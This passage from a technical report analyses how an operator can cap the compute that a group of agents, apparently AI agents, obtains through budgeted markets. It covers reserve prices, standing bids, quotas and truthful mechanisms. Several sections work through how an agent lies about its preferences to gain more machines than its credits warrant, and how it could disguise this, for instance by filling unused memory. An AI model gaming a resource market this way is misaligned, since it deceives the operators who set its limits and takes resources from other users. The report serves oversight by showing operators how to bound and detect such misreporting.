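where $B_O$ is the outsiders' total budget, and repeat this each time supply changes. When the pool grows to 200 chips, the group's budget has to fall from 20 credits to 8.9. Even this works only while outsiders spend everything.

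### Reserve prices

In the examples so far, the group gets too much because some resource is cheap. The operator can limit this by refusing to sell below a reserve price $r$. Each chip then costs at least $r$ credits, so the group gets at most $B_S/r$ chips, whatever anyone reports and however little the outsiders want. With $r = 1$ in the 100-chip example, the group gets 20 chips, the outsiders get 30, and 50 go unused.

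If there are several chip types, the operator can set the reserve price of each at $r\,w_j$, in proportion to its compute. The group then gets at most $B_S/r$ units of compute in total. Every type needs a reserve price, because the group could take large amounts of any type that lacked one.

Outsiders must pay the reserve price too. Suppose the pool grows to 200 chips while the total number of credits stays at 100. At a reserve price of 1 credit per chip, only 100 chips sell, and the other 100 sit idle even though outsiders want them. The operator can fix this by giving the outsiders another 100 credits, so that they can buy 180 chips.

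Google used reserve prices for another purpose in an experimental market from around 2009. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025) describes auctions in which engineering teams traded processors, memory and disk space. Each resource's reserve price was its cost multiplied by a weight that rose with its utilisation. The weight was above 1 in overused clusters and at most 1 in underused ones, so teams had a reason to move to emptier clusters.

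This formula weakens a cap on a group because it sets the reserve price lowest where demand is weakest, which is where the group can take the most computing power. If the weight at full utilisation is four times the weight at zero, the group's limit can loosen by a factor of four. An operator who wants a firm limit has to keep the reserve price fixed when demand drops.

Stokely and colleagues also saw some teams enter arbitrarily low bids in the earlier auctions, because the teams expected little competition and thought Google would sell its surplus without reserve prices.

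In equilibrium, every good with a positive price normally sells out. A reserve price can leave some of a good unsold, so the operator needs a slightly different definition of equilibrium. *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions* (2021), which studies auctions where bidders have budgets, lets the seller hold back part of a good when the highest bid equals the reserve price. It shows that this amounts to adding an imaginary buyer who values each good at its reserve price and never runs out of money.

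### Standing bids

The operator can also become a buyer itself, with a fixed number of credits. If it bids $K$ credits on a good in every round, the group's fraction of that good is at most

$$\frac{B_S}{B_S + K}.$$

To cap the group's share at $\sigma$, the operator needs $K = B_S(1-\sigma)/\sigma$ credits. If the group has $B_S = 20$ credits and the cap is 20%, the operator needs 80. When outsiders want only 30 of the 100 chips, the price rises to 1.43 credits per chip, the group gets 14 chips, and the operator ends up with 56.

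A standing bid is wasteful when demand is high. If the outsiders spend all 80 of their credits, the group would get only 20 of the 100 chips even without the operator's bid. With the bid, the operator gets 44 chips, the outsiders get 44, and the group gets 11. The operator could run its own interruptible work on its chips, but that is a poor substitute for leaving them to people who want them.

The operator can avoid most of this waste by bidding only the difference between 80 credits and what the outsiders spend. The group then gets 20 chips whether the outsiders want 30 chips or spend all their credits. The operator holds 50 chips in the first case and none in the second. Since the group can put its whole budget into one chip type, the operator has to be ready to top up the outsiders' spending on every type to 80 credits.

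A bid that grows with supply caps quantity instead. *Attribution Markets* (Ishbulatov, 2026) uses a Fisher market to credit hours of completed work to planned tasks. The tasks are buyers, the hours are goods, and a standing bid of $\rho$ credits per hour absorbs work that doesn't fit any task well. The price of an hour therefore never falls below $\rho$, and a task with budget $b$ can get at most $b/\rho$ hours. A reserve price gives the same formula, but the standing bid takes some of every good even when demand is strong.

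### Quotas

A plain quota limits the group to $Q$ chips, or to a fraction $\sigma$ of the supply, whatever the prices are. The table shows how many chips the group gets under each rule in the example with one chip type, where the group has 20 credits and the outsiders have 80. Brackets show the number of idle chips, including those the operator buys.

| Rule | 100 chips, outsiders want 30 | 100 chips, everyone wants more | 200 chips, everyone wants more |
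|---|---|---|---|
| Budget alone | 70 (0) | 20 (0) | 40 (0) |
| Reserve price of 1 | 20 (50) | 20 (0) | 20 (100) |
| Standing bid of 80 | 14 (56) | 11 (44) | 22 (89) |
| Top-up bid to 80 | 20 (50) | 20 (0) | 40 (0) |
| Quota of 20 chips | 20 (50) | 20 (0) | 20 (0) |

The quota holds the group to 20 chips in every case and never wastes more chips than the reserve price does. Any rule that held the group to 20 chips would leave the 50 chips in the first column idle, since nobody outside the group wants them.

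A ceiling on one group's use sets no chips aside, so outsiders can use whatever the group leaves. Fixed allocations at Google did set chips aside for particular business units, and others could not easily use what was left. *Quota Marketplace* compares two pools of the same popular chip type at Google, each with hundreds of thousands of chips. Average occupancy was 75% in the pool where administrators gave teams fixed allocations and 93% in the market. Because those allocations reserved chips, the difference does not show that a ceiling would lower occupancy.

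Deng and colleagues make a related argument against giving each team a share of every resource in proportion to its priority. A team's share of a resource it can't use is wasted, and someone has to recompute all the shares whenever supply or demand changes. This is a good reason to use a market to divide compute among many teams with different needs, but a weaker argument against a single limit on one group.

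A quota alone is the better limit when there is one chip type, or several that are nearly interchangeable. It is also better when the pool often has spare capacity, because market prices would then be too low to restrain anyone. A market is worth the trouble when chip types differ and agents need different ones, or when the operator can't judge which jobs matter most. A quota requires the operator to count the group's chips across every type and site, whereas a budget with reserve prices enforces its limit through the credit accounts.

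### Putting a quota inside a market

An operator can set both a budget and limits on what each agent may hold, but the combination complicates pricing. Jalota, Pavone and colleagues (2021) studied buyers under both constraints in *Fisher Markets with Linear Constraints*. Equilibrium prices may not exist in such markets, because the limits can stop buyers from spending all their money or from buying everything on offer. When equilibrium prices do exist, some may be negative, and there may be more than one set.

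Jalota and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists under two conditions. Each good must have a buyer who values it and may buy any amount of it, and each buyer must value some good that none of its limits covers. The second condition is fairly easy to meet if buyers may keep unspent credits, since those credits can serve as the unlimited good.

Limits on how much an agent may hold can also make its demand for a chip rise with the chip's price. In an example from Jalota and colleagues, recast here in terms of chips, an agent has one credit and may hold at most one chip's worth of time across both new and old chips. It values a new chip at 2 and an old one at 1, and the prices are 3 and 0.5. The agent buys 0.2 of a new chip and 0.8 of an old one. If the price of old chips rises to 1, buying any time on a new chip would leave the agent with less than one chip's worth of time in total, so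 it buys a whole old chip instead. An operator who raises prices to reduce excess demand could therefore increase it.

These problems arise when the limit is part of the buyer's own decision and has no price. *Toward Energy and Location-Aware Resource Allocation in Next Generation Networks* (Datar and Merluzzi, 2025) puts its limits into the Eisenberg-Gale programme instead. In its model, service providers with fixed budgets buy radio and computing capacity, subject to ceilings on energy use at each location and in total. The operator adds each ceiling's multiplier to prices as a tax on the energy that a resource uses. The tax is zero while energy use is below that ceiling.

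Their ceilings cover all buyers together, but the method also works for one group. The operator adds the constraint

$$\sum_{i \in S} \sum_j w_j x_{ij} \le Q$$

to the programme. If $\mu$ is its multiplier, outsiders pay $p_j$ for good $j$ and members of the group pay $p_j + \mu w_j$. With the utilities that the programme allows, each member still spends its whole budget and gets the best bundle it can afford at the prices it faces.

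Suppose the operator in the two-chip example wants to limit B to 40% of the machines, or 0.8 units. Prices become 62.5 for G and 20.8 for T, and B pays a surcharge of 20.8 per unit of either chip. B gets 0.16 units of G and 0.64 of T. Its utility falls from 1.2 to 0.96, while A's rises from 2.7 to 2.88. B now holds more of G than without the quota, because a limit on the number of machines gives it a reason to choose the ones it values more. If the operator is worried about speed, the quota should be set in compute rather than in machines.

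### Setting the budget

An operator who has a target share or quantity in mind can work towards a budget as follows.

1. Choose the weights $w_j$ that convert each chip type into a common unit, and write down the target as a share $\sigma$ or a quantity $Q$.
2. For a share cap, start from the credits $E_O$ that outsiders actually spend: $B_S = E_O\,\sigma/(1-\sigma)$. If outsiders have 80 credits but usually save 20 of them, a 20% target gives the group 15 credits, not 20.
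3. Compute the equilibrium with that budget, count the group's compute, and lower the budget until the count meets the target.
4. Repeat the calculation with the lowest outside demand that seems plausible. If outsiders might want less than a fraction $1-\sigma$ of the pool, no budget will hold the share by itself, and the operator needs a top-up bid or a quota.
5. For a quantity cap, use a quota, or set reserve prices of $r\,w_j$ with $r = B_S/Q$. With reserve prices, give outsiders at least $r(W-Q)$ credits so that the rest of the pool can sell, and update that number when supply changes.

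Step 3 needs a new calculation each time because prices change with the budget. In the two-chip example, B has 55% of the machines with 40 credits. To bring it down to 40% of the machines, an operator has to cut its budget to 20 credits. A proportional cut to 29 credits, with the other 71 going to A, would still leave B with half the machines, because T would become cheaper and B would buy all of it. With 20 credits, B has a utility of 0.8. Under the quota with a surcharge, B had the same number of machines and a utility of 0.96, so the quota meets this target with a smaller loss of utility for B.

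### Signs that the limit is slack

A falling price is the first thing to watch for. If the pool of compute has grown, the group's share may be unchanged even though it gets more compute. If supply is the same and outsiders have more unspent credits than usual, they probably want less compute, and the group may be getting what they leave. If the price stays at the reserve price, the reserve price is now limiting the group, which would get more compute without it.

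The operator should also check the price of each chip type separately, since an average can hide a low price for one type. If the group is the only buyer of a type, its own spending sets the price, and it can get the whole supply for a single credit. The operator should watch new chip types especially closely in their first weeks. It can also track the group's compute per credit divided by the pool's average. When all credits are spent, this ratio times the group's share of the credits is its share of the compute, so a group with 20% of the credits and a ratio of 2 has 40% of the compute.

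## How much one agent gains by misreporting

The previous section assumed that agents report their preferences honestly. An agent that knows how the operator computes prices can often get more compute for the same credits by misreporting its preferences. Brânzei and colleagues show this with two buyers, who have one credit each, and one unit each of two goods. Buyer 1 values only good 1, and buyer 2 values a unit of either good at 0.5. If both are honest, each good costs one credit. Buyer 1 gets all of good 1, and buyer 2 gets all of good 2, so buyer 2's utility is 0.5.

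Suppose buyer 2 instead reports values of 0.9 for good 1 and 0.1 for good 2. Under that report, it buys both goods only if good 1 costs nine times as much as good 2. The prices must still add up to the two credits in the market, so they become 1.8 and 0.2. Buyer 2 pays 0.2 credits for all of good 2 and spends the other 0.8 on 0.44 units of good 1. Its true utility rises to 0.72, and it holds 72% of the machines with half the credits. Buyer 1 still spends its whole credit on good 1 but gets only 0.56 units.

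Buyer 2 gains from a false report because the report changes the prices. It still stays within its budget, spending one credit as it would after an honest report. Nobody else wants good 2, so only buyer 2's reported interest keeps the price of good 2 up. The table shows the effect of buyer 2 reporting less and less interest in good 2.

| Reported values | Prices | Units of good 1 | True utility | Share of machines |
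|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), honest | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 1.50 and 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 67% |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1.80 and 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 72% |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 1.98 and 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 75% |

Exaggerating too much can lower an agent's utility. In the earlier example with chip types G and T, agent B had 40 of the 100 credits and values of (2, 1), while agent A had values of (3, 1). B got all of T and a little of G, for a utility of 1.2. If B reports (2.9, 1), the price of T falls from 33.3 to 25.6 credits, and B's utility rises to 1.39. If it reports (4, 1), it appears to want G more than A does. A then gets T, and B's utility falls to 1.07. A cannot gain from any false report here, because it buys only G and cannot make G cheaper.

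B does not need to know A's values to find a good lie. If the market runs every hour, B can understate its interest in T slightly more each time, and back off when it no longer gets all of T.

### The incentive ratio

The incentive ratio is the largest factor by which one buyer can raise its utility by misreporting. It comes from Chen, Deng and Zhang's *How Profitable are Strategic Behaviors in a Market?* (2011). For buyer $i$ with true utility function $u_i$ and budget $B_i$, it is

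$$\zeta_i = \sup \frac{u_i\big(x_i(u_i', B_i')\big)}{u_i\big(x_i(u_i, B_i)\big)},$$

where $x_i(\cdot)$ is the bundle that buyer $i$ gets after a given report. The supremum covers everything the other buyers might report, every false utility function $u_i'$ of the same type as the true one, and every budget $B_i' \le B_i$. A buyer can hide credits, but it cannot invent them. The true function $u_i$ appears on both lines of the fraction, because the buyer cares about what the bundle is really worth to it. A market's incentive ratio is the highest ratio of any buyer in it, and a ratio of 1 means that nobody can gain by lying.

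*Incentive ratio* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) gives bounds on the ratio for the three standard utility functions. The ratio is at most 2 with linear or Leontief utilities, and at most $e^{1/e} \approx 1.445$ with Cobb-Douglas utilities. All three bounds are tight, meaning that some markets come arbitrarily close to them.

The Cobb-Douglas number comes from an extreme market in which a buyer with a tiny budget truly wants to spend $1/e$ (about 37%) of it on a popular good and the rest on a good that almost nobody else wants. A very small part of that budget buys nearly all of the unpopular good, so the buyer claims to care almost only about the popular one and gets about $e$ times as much of it. Since the popular good has an exponent of $1/e$ in the buyer's utility function, the buyer's utility rises by a factor of $e^{1/e}$. Gains in less extreme markets are much smaller. In one of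 Chen and colleagues' examples, two buyers have equal budgets and opposite tastes, and one raises its utility by 3% by claiming to like both goods equally.

The bound for linear utilities follows from a lemma by Brânzei and colleagues. When one buyer changes its report, the price increases total at most that buyer's budget. All prices add up to the same number of credits before and after, so the price decreases also total at most that budget.

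Take a buyer with budget $B$ and one unit of each good. Let $p$ be the prices after an honest report and $u$ the buyer's utility. Let $p'$, $x'$ and $u'$ be the prices, its bundle and its true utility after a false report. At the honest prices, no good gives the buyer more than $u/B$ of value per credit, so

$$u' \le \frac{u}{B} \sum_j p_j x_j'.$$

The sum is what the new bundle would have cost at the old prices. It equals the bundle's actual cost, which is at most $B$, plus $\sum_j (p_j - p_j')\,x_j'$. Only goods that became cheaper add to this last sum. If the buyer gets at most a fraction $\alpha$ of any of them, they add at most $\alpha B$. Therefore

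$$u' \le (1 + \alpha)\,u.$$

Since $\alpha$ cannot exceed 1, the buyer can at most double its utility. Chen and colleagues use a longer argument of the same kind to cover every market where a rise in one good's price never reduces demand for the others. That condition does not hold for Leontief buyers, so the bound for Leontief buyers needs a separate proof, which reduces a market of any size to one with two buyers and two goods.

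### Utility is not a count of machines

The incentive ratio limits how much a buyer can raise its utility by misreporting. An operator who wants to limit compute needs to know how many machines the buyer gets, and that number can change quite differently from the buyer's utility.

In a market that comes close to the linear bound, one buyer has 1 of the 100 credits and values the two goods at 1 and 99. The other buyer has the remaining 99 credits and values the goods at 1 and 9,999. If both report honestly, the small buyer gets all of good 1 and none of good 2. If the small buyer instead reports the other buyer's values, or values just short of them, good 1 becomes almost free, and the small buyer spends nearly its whole credit on 0.01 units of good 2. Its utility nearly doubles, from 1 to 1.98, while its total holding rises from 1 machine to 1.01.

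A misreport can also change an agent's holdings a lot without making it better off. Suppose other buyers' demand fixes the price of a new chip at 20 credits and that of an old chip at 1. An agent with 20 credits does 20 times as much work on a new chip as on an old one, so it is equally happy with one new chip or 20 old ones. It can get either by slightly misreporting how much it values each kind of chip. The incentive ratio shows no gain, even though the number of machines the agent holds changes by a factor of 20.

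With Leontief demands, a false report can leave an agent holding resources it does not use. In an example from Chen and colleagues, recast here in terms of chips and memory, agent 1 has two thirds of the credits and needs twice as large a fraction of the chips as of the memory. Agent 2 has the other third and needs the reverse. If both agents report honestly, agent 1 gets two thirds of the chips and one third of the memory. If agent 1 instead claims to need chips and memory in a ratio of 5 to 4, it gets 83% of the chips and 67% of the memory. Its utility rises by 25%, but its share of all resources rises from 50% to 75%, and it cannot use more than a third of the memory it holds.

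An operator can still turn the incentive ratio into a limit on compute by considering a buyer that wants only compute. Such a buyer values each good at the weight $w_j$ that the operator uses to count it, so its utility equals the compute it receives. Chen and colleagues prove a slightly better bound of $2 - b$, where $b$ is the buyer's budget share, for linear utilities and others in the same class that double when the bundle doubles. If honest reports would give the buyer a share $b$ of the compute, lying can raise that share to at most $b(2-b)$. A buyer with 20% of the credits could then reach up to 36%. To keep it under 20%, the operator would have to cut its budget share to about 10.6%.

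Reserve prices are a simpler defence when they suit the pool, because they apply regardless of what anyone reports. In the first example, a reserve price of one credit on each good would have limited buyer 2 to at most one machine.

### When the gain shrinks

The bound of $2 - b$ is highest for small buyers, but a small buyer comes close to doubling its utility only if it is also the main buyer of some good, as in the example where one credit in a hundred bought all of good 1. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2016), in *Incentives for Strategic Behavior in Fisher Market Games*, found that the possible gain falls linearly as a buyer's largest share of any good falls. In a large market where every buyer gets only a small part of each good, the gain goes to zero.

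The bound of $1+\alpha$ from the proof above has the same form. Because $\alpha$ refers to what the buyer actually received, an operator can calculate it from the allocation without knowing anyone's true values. If utilities are linear and an agent received no more than 5% of any chip type, lying cannot have raised its utility by more than 5%.

Having many buyers does not by itself keep the gain from misreporting small. A pool may have thousands of users but only one agent that has learned to use a particular chip type well. For Leontief markets, Chen and colleagues prove that the worst-case gain is the same with two buyers as with any larger number, and likewise for goods.

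An agent seems to gain much less by misreporting in ordinary markets than in the worst ones. In their 2022 paper, Chen and colleagues drew values and budgets at random for 10 to 30 buyers and 10 to 100 goods. For each market size, they generated 100 markets and tried 1,000 random false reports in each. The best of these reports raised utility by 15%, and in some markets none of them helped. *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* (2017) reports similar simulations for advertising auctions with budgets. Bidders who scaled their values and budgets up or down rarely gained, and gained less often in larger markets. This is weak evidence about Fisher markets, where multiplying all of one's values by the same number changes nothing and the profitable lies are about relative values.

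Random guesses also understate what a determined agent could find. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Proportional Fairness Mechanism for Resource Allocation Without Money*, developed a method for improving a false report step by step, by computing how the buyer's true utility responds to each change. They built it to measure how exploitable the market rule is, but an agent that can estimate the other buyers' values could use it to exploit the rule.

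An incentive ratio of 2 means that an agent can at most double its utility by misreporting. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division*, give the usual reasons for considering this modest. The worst case assumes a liar who knows everyone else's preferences and can solve a hard optimisation problem, and people do not always maximise their utility. These reasons are weaker for AI agents, which can run the solver themselves and learn about the other buyers from prices over thousands of rounds.

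### Markets where the bound fails

The bound of 2 depends on how the other buyers behave. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the gain from misreporting has no upper limit. In it, the other buyer urgently needs a certain amount of one good and has little interest in anything more.

In this report's terms, the pool has one unit each of two chip types, G and T. The agent has 20 of the 100 credits and values both types equally. An outsider has the other 80 credits and values T nine times as much as G for the first 0.89 units, then the same as G. If the agent is honest, each type costs 50 credits per unit, and the agent gets 0.4 units in total, or 20% of the pool.

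If the agent pretends to value T nine times as highly as G, the price of T rises to 90 credits and the price of G falls to 10. The outsider has to spend its entire budget on the T it needs, so the agent can buy all of G for 10 credits and spend the rest of its budget on 0.11 units of T. This gives the agent 56% of the machines for 20% of the credits. With a budget of 1%, the same misreport would raise its utility about fiftyfold.

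Outsiders like this one seem likely in a real pool. A team that has to keep a service running may need a fixed number of chips of one type at almost any price, so when the price of that type rises, the team has fewer credits left for everything else. A reserve price of 50 credits on each chip type would have limited the agent to 0.4 units.

The bound also assumes that credits are worthless after the round. If buyers value the money they keep, they can gain by withholding it, and Mehta et al. observe that this gain can be unbounded. The gain from misreporting can also be unbounded if buyers earn their budgets by selling goods, according to *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (2016).

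### Mechanisms that make honesty the best policy

A mechanism is truthful if no buyer can gain by misreporting. The simplest truthful mechanism ignores reports and gives each buyer a share of every good equal to its share of the total budget, but this gives up the gains from trade.

Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (2012), designed a truthful mechanism that keeps some of those gains. Their Partial Allocation mechanism works in three steps:

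1. The operator computes the market allocation $x^*$ from the reports.
2. For each buyer $i$, it computes the allocation $x^*_{-i}$ that the others would get if buyer $i$ were absent.
3. It gives buyer $i$ only a fraction $f_i$ of its market bundle and leaves the rest unused, where

$$f_i = \left(\prod_{k \ne i} \left(\frac{u_k(x^*)}{u_k(x^*_{-i})}\right)^{B_k}\right)^{1/B_i}.$$

Buyer $i$ keeps a smaller fraction of its bundle the more its presence reduces the others' utility. In the two-buyer example, buyer 1 would be no better off without buyer 2, so buyer 2 keeps all of good 2. Without buyer 1, buyer 2 would get both goods and double its utility, so buyer 1 keeps only half of good 1, and nobody gets the other half. If buyer 2 now reports (0.9, 0.1), the market step again awards it 0.44 units of good 1. This leaves buyer 1 with 56% of the utility it would have alone, so buyer 2 keeps only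 56% of its bundle. Buyer 2's utility is then 0.40, compared with 0.50 if it reports truthfully.

Buyer $i$ can never gain by misreporting under this rule. The denominator of $f_i$ does not depend on its report. When its final utility is raised to the power $B_i$, the part that its report can influence is the product of all buyers' utilities, each raised to the power of that buyer's budget. The Eisenberg-Gale programme maximises this product using the reported utilities, so buyer $i$ does best when its report is honest.

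Preventing gains from misreporting in this way leaves some computing power unused. Cole and colleagues prove that every buyer still gets at least $1/e$, or about 37%, of the utility it would have in the market equilibrium. The minimum is 50% for a buyer with half the credits and 41% for one with a fifth. When there is only one good, each buyer gets only the minimum for its share of the credits. With one chip type and 100 equal users, each user would keep 37% of its share and 63% of the pool would stand idle, even though no user could have gained by misreporting.

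Cole and colleagues show that with $n$ buyers and linear utilities, no truthful mechanism can guarantee every buyer more than a fraction $(n+1)/2n$ of its equilibrium utility. This limit is three quarters for two buyers and approaches half as the number of buyers grows.

Much better results are possible when demand for every good is high. For buyers with equal budgets and linear utilities, Cole and colleagues' Strong Demand Matching mechanism assigns each buyer to a single good. It raises the prices of goods that too many buyers want until every buyer can be matched to one of its favourites at those prices, then gives each buyer as much of that good as its budget buys. If every good would attract the full budgets of at least $k$ buyers in the market equilibrium, each buyer gets at least $k/(k+1)$ of its equilibrium utility. For example, if every chip type would attract the budgets of 20 users,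 each user gets at least 95%. A pool with many users and few chip types could meet this condition, but not if it included a new or unpopular chip type.

Dominant Resource Fairness is a truthful alternative for Leontief demands. A user's dominant resource is the one of which it needs the largest fraction. The mechanism raises all users' shares of their dominant resources together until some resource runs out. If users have different priorities, their shares are proportional to their weights. In the chips-and-memory example, with weights of two thirds and one third, agent 1 would get 80% of the chips and 40% of the memory. Falsely claiming a ratio of 5 to 4, which let it do more work in the market, would reduce its share of the chips to 77% here, so it would do less work.

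The mechanism leaves 20% of the memory idle in this example. Compared with the honest market, agent 2 completes 60% as much work and agent 1 completes 20% more. Cole and colleagues note that other researchers have found the mechanism inefficient, and that its designers would have preferred the market allocation if that allocation were truthful. The mechanism also doesn't cap an agent's share of each resource at its share of the weight, since agent 1 has two thirds of the weight but gets 80% of the chips.

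### Accepting some misreporting

*The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (Bei, Tao and colleagues, 2023) raises the fraction $f_i$ to a power $c$ between 0 and 1, where $c = 0$ gives the ordinary market and $c = 1$ gives Partial Allocation. With equal budgets, the incentive ratio is then at most $2^{1-c}$, and every buyer gets at least $e^{-c}$ times its equilibrium utility.

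At $c = 0.5$, a lie can raise a buyer's utility by at most 41%, and every buyer gets at least 61% of its equilibrium utility. In the two-buyer example, buyer 2 would gain about 8% by reporting (0.9, 0.1), compared with 44% in the Fisher market. If both buyers were honest, buyer 1 would keep 71% of good 1. Room for improvement is limited, because Bei and colleagues also show that no mechanism without randomness and with an incentive ratio of at most $2^{1-c}$ can guarantee every buyer more than $2^{-c}$ of its equilibrium utility, which is 71% at $c = 0.5$.

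Zeng and colleagues train a neural network to make this trade-off and name GPU hours as one possible use. The network starts from the market rule, estimates which allocation would be most open to exploitation, and pushes the outcome away from it. Training on past samples of demand aims to keep Nash social welfare high while holding the average gain from misreporting below a chosen level. A limit on the average is a weak guarantee against an agent that can look for the unusual rounds in which lying gains it a lot, whereas the bounds of Bei and colleagues hold in every round.

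### Finding false reports in the logs

An operator can also keep the ordinary market and compare agents' reports with their measured work. In the first example, buyer 2 claims that good 1 is worth nine times as much to it as good 2, but it does the same amount of work per hour on both. To make its logs match its report, it would have to work on good 2 at a ninth of its speed on good 1. That would give it a utility of 0.28, compared with 0.5 for reporting honestly. Regular measurement can therefore remove the gain from this lie, as long as the agent cannot tell when the operator is measuring.

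With Leontief demands, idle capacity is a sign of misreporting. In the chips-and-memory example, agent 1 leaves 37.5% of its memory unused every round. This sign is easier to disguise, because the agent can fill the spare memory with pointless data at little loss to itself. The operator would then have to judge whether the work is useful, which is hard for many AI workloads.

The timing of changes in reports can also help reveal misreporting. An honest report depends on the agent's own work, while the most profitable false report depends on other buyers' values. For example, B gains most by reporting a ratio just short of A's 3 to 1. If A's values change and B's report follows a few rounds later, even though B is still running the same jobs, B is probably adjusting its report to the market.

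Checking every agent would take a lot of work, but when chip types substitute for one another, the operator can use the bound of $1+\alpha$ to decide which agents to check first. It can rank agents by their largest share of any one chip type and ignore those with only a few per cent. For the others, it can solve the programme again with the measured values in place of the reported ones. If B reports (2.9, 1) but the logged values are (2, 1), the second calculation gives B a utility of 1.2. B actually got 1.39, so the false report raised its utility by about 16%.

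A single mismatch is weak evidence of misreporting, since an agent may misjudge how fast its code will run on a new chip. But honest mistakes should fall in both directions, and some would leave the agent with less compute. An agent whose errors always lower the price of the chip type it buys most is much more likely to be misreporting deliberately.

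## Letting agents place bids instead of reports: the Trading Post

An operator can also avoid false reports by not asking for reports. In the Trading Post, each buyer divides its budget among the goods. The price of a good is the total spent on it divided by its supply, and each buyer gets the fraction of the good that it paid for. If buyer $i$ bids $b_{ij}$ credits on good $j$, then

$$p_j = \frac{1}{s_j}\sum_k b_{kj}, \qquad x_{ij} = \frac{b_{ij}}{\sum_k b_{kj}}\, s_j.$$

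If three agents bid 30, 15 and 5 credits on 100 chip-hours, an hour costs half a credit and the agents get 60, 30 and 10 hours. The operator can work this out without solving an optimisation problem.

The price rule appears in Shapley's *Noncooperative General Exchange* (1974), and the mechanism is usually named after Shapley and Shubik, who wrote *Trade Using One Commodity as a Means of Payment* (1977). In *The Proportional-Share Allocation Market for Computational Resources*, Feldman, Lai and Zhang applied it to computers shared by users with fixed budgets. Tycoon, a system of this kind, was running at HP Labs and CERN in 2008, partly because operating systems already had schedulers that divide a machine in proportion to weights.

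The Trading Post uses the same allocation rule as proportional response, mentioned earlier as a way to find equilibrium prices, but it lets agents bid however they like instead of making them update their bids by a fixed formula.

### What a buyer can still influence

When an agent misreports in a Fisher market, the operator recomputes everyone's purchases, so the false report can redirect other buyers' credits and even change the price of a good the agent doesn't buy. Brânzei and colleagues point out that neither can happen in the Trading Post. An agent that changes its bids there doesn't change anyone else's, and affects only the prices of goods it pays for.

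This makes a large difference in the previous section's example, where an outsider urgently needed T chips. The agent, with 20 of the 100 credits, got 56% of the machines by pretending to want T. In the Trading Post, it has to spend credits on T to make T expensive. In the only Nash equilibrium, the agent bids 6.3 credits on T and 13.7 on G, the outsider bids 50.2 and 29.8, and the agent gets 21% of the machines. If the agent can fix its bids before the outsider responds, it does best by bidding about 10 credits on each type, which gets it 27% of the machines.

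A buyer can still bid strategically, because each credit it adds to a good also raises the price of the share it already has. Suppose the other buyers have bid $y_j$ credits on good $j$, and the whole supply of the good is worth $w_j$ to a buyer with linear utility. If the buyer bids $x_j$, one more credit is worth $w_j y_j/(x_j+y_j)^2$. The buyer does best when this number is the same for every good it bids on. Feldman and colleagues solve for the bids:

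$$x_j = \frac{\sqrt{w_j y_j}}{\sum_k \sqrt{w_k y_k}}\Big(X + \sum_k y_k\Big) - y_j,$$

where $X$ is the buyer's budget and the sums cover the goods it bids on. Those are the goods with the highest $w_j/y_j$, and the buyer keeps adding goods to the list as long as the formula gives a positive bid for each.

In the market equilibrium of the two-chip example, agent A spends all 60 of its credits on G. But those credits make up 90% of the price of G, so in the Trading Post A gains by moving some of them to T. In the Nash equilibrium, A bids 44.3 credits on G and 15.7 on T, and agent B bids 26.1 on G and 13.9 on T.

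| Outcome | A's utility | B's utility | B's share of machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60:40 split of each type | 2.40 | 1.20 | 40% |
| Fisher market, honest reports | 2.70 | 1.20 | 55% |
| Trading Post, strategic bids | 2.42 | 1.21 | 42% |

The agents lose nearly all their gains from trade. B's holding moves closer to its 40% share of the credits, which suits an operator who wants budget shares to match machine shares. The loss shrinks when each buyer has little effect on prices. If ten A agents split A's budget equally and ten B agents do the same with B's, the A agents have a total utility of 2.62 and the B agents 1.25.

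Strategic bidding can also give an agent a share of the machines that differs from its share of the credits. Suppose two agents have 50 credits each, and each values its favourite chip type nine times as much as the other's favourite. In one equilibrium, each bids 45 credits on its favourite and gets half of the machines overall. In another, the second agent bids 27 credits on the first agent's favourite. The first agent then bids 49.5 credits there to protect its share, which leaves only half a credit for the other type. The second agent gets 98% of its own favourite for 23 credits and ends up with two thirds of all machines, despite having half the credits. Feldman and colleagues found that such unequal equilibria exist whenever the two agents' preferences are opposite and stronger than about six to one.

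### A guaranteed share for outsiders

However the other buyers coordinate, an outsider in the Trading Post can secure its budget share of every good. Let $B_i$ be the outsider's budget, $B$ the sum of all budgets, and $D_j$ the amount that everyone else spends on good $j$. Suppose the others spend all their credits, so that the $D_j$ add up to $B - B_i$. The outsider spreads its budget in the same proportions as they do:

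$$b_{ij} = \frac{B_i\,D_j}{B - B_i}.$$

These bids add up to $B_i$, so the outsider can afford them. Its fraction of good $j$ is

$$\frac{b_{ij}}{b_{ij}+D_j} = \frac{B_i D_j}{B_i D_j + (B-B_i)D_j} = \frac{B_i}{B}.$$

Since $D_j$ cancels, the others cannot change the result by moving credits between goods. If they hold credits back, an outsider that matches their proportions gets more than $B_i/B$.

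In a Nash equilibrium, a buyer cannot gain by switching to these bids, so it must already have a bundle it likes at least as much as the one they would buy. If its utility is concave, it gets at least a fraction $B_i/B$ of the utility it would have from the whole pool. Brânzei and colleagues show that every Nash equilibrium of the Fisher market mechanism gives each buyer at least this much utility, because a buyer that reports honestly can always afford its budget share of everything. The Trading Post strategy also secures a fixed fraction of each good, without anyone knowing what the buyer values.

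The outsider needs to know only the total that others spend on each good. Feldman and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a machine can publish the sum of its bids without revealing any individual bid. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026), language-model agents bid for a single resource under the same proportional rule and with similar information. They see past totals for the market, but not how many opponents they have or what those opponents want.

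But past totals are not quite enough for the guarantee. Suppose an outsider has 20 credits, and in the last round the others spent 40 on chips and 40 on memory. The outsider bids 10 on each. If the others now switch to 70 on chips and 10 on memory, the outsider gets 12.5% of the chips and half of the memory. If it needs equal fractions of both, it can do only 12.5% of the work it could do with the whole pool, instead of 20%.

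The operator can fix this by letting buyers ask for their budget share of every good, then filling in those buyers' bids once the others have bid. In effect, it sets aside a fraction $B_i/B$ of each good for each buyer $i$ that chooses this option and divides the rest among the other buyers in proportion to their bids.

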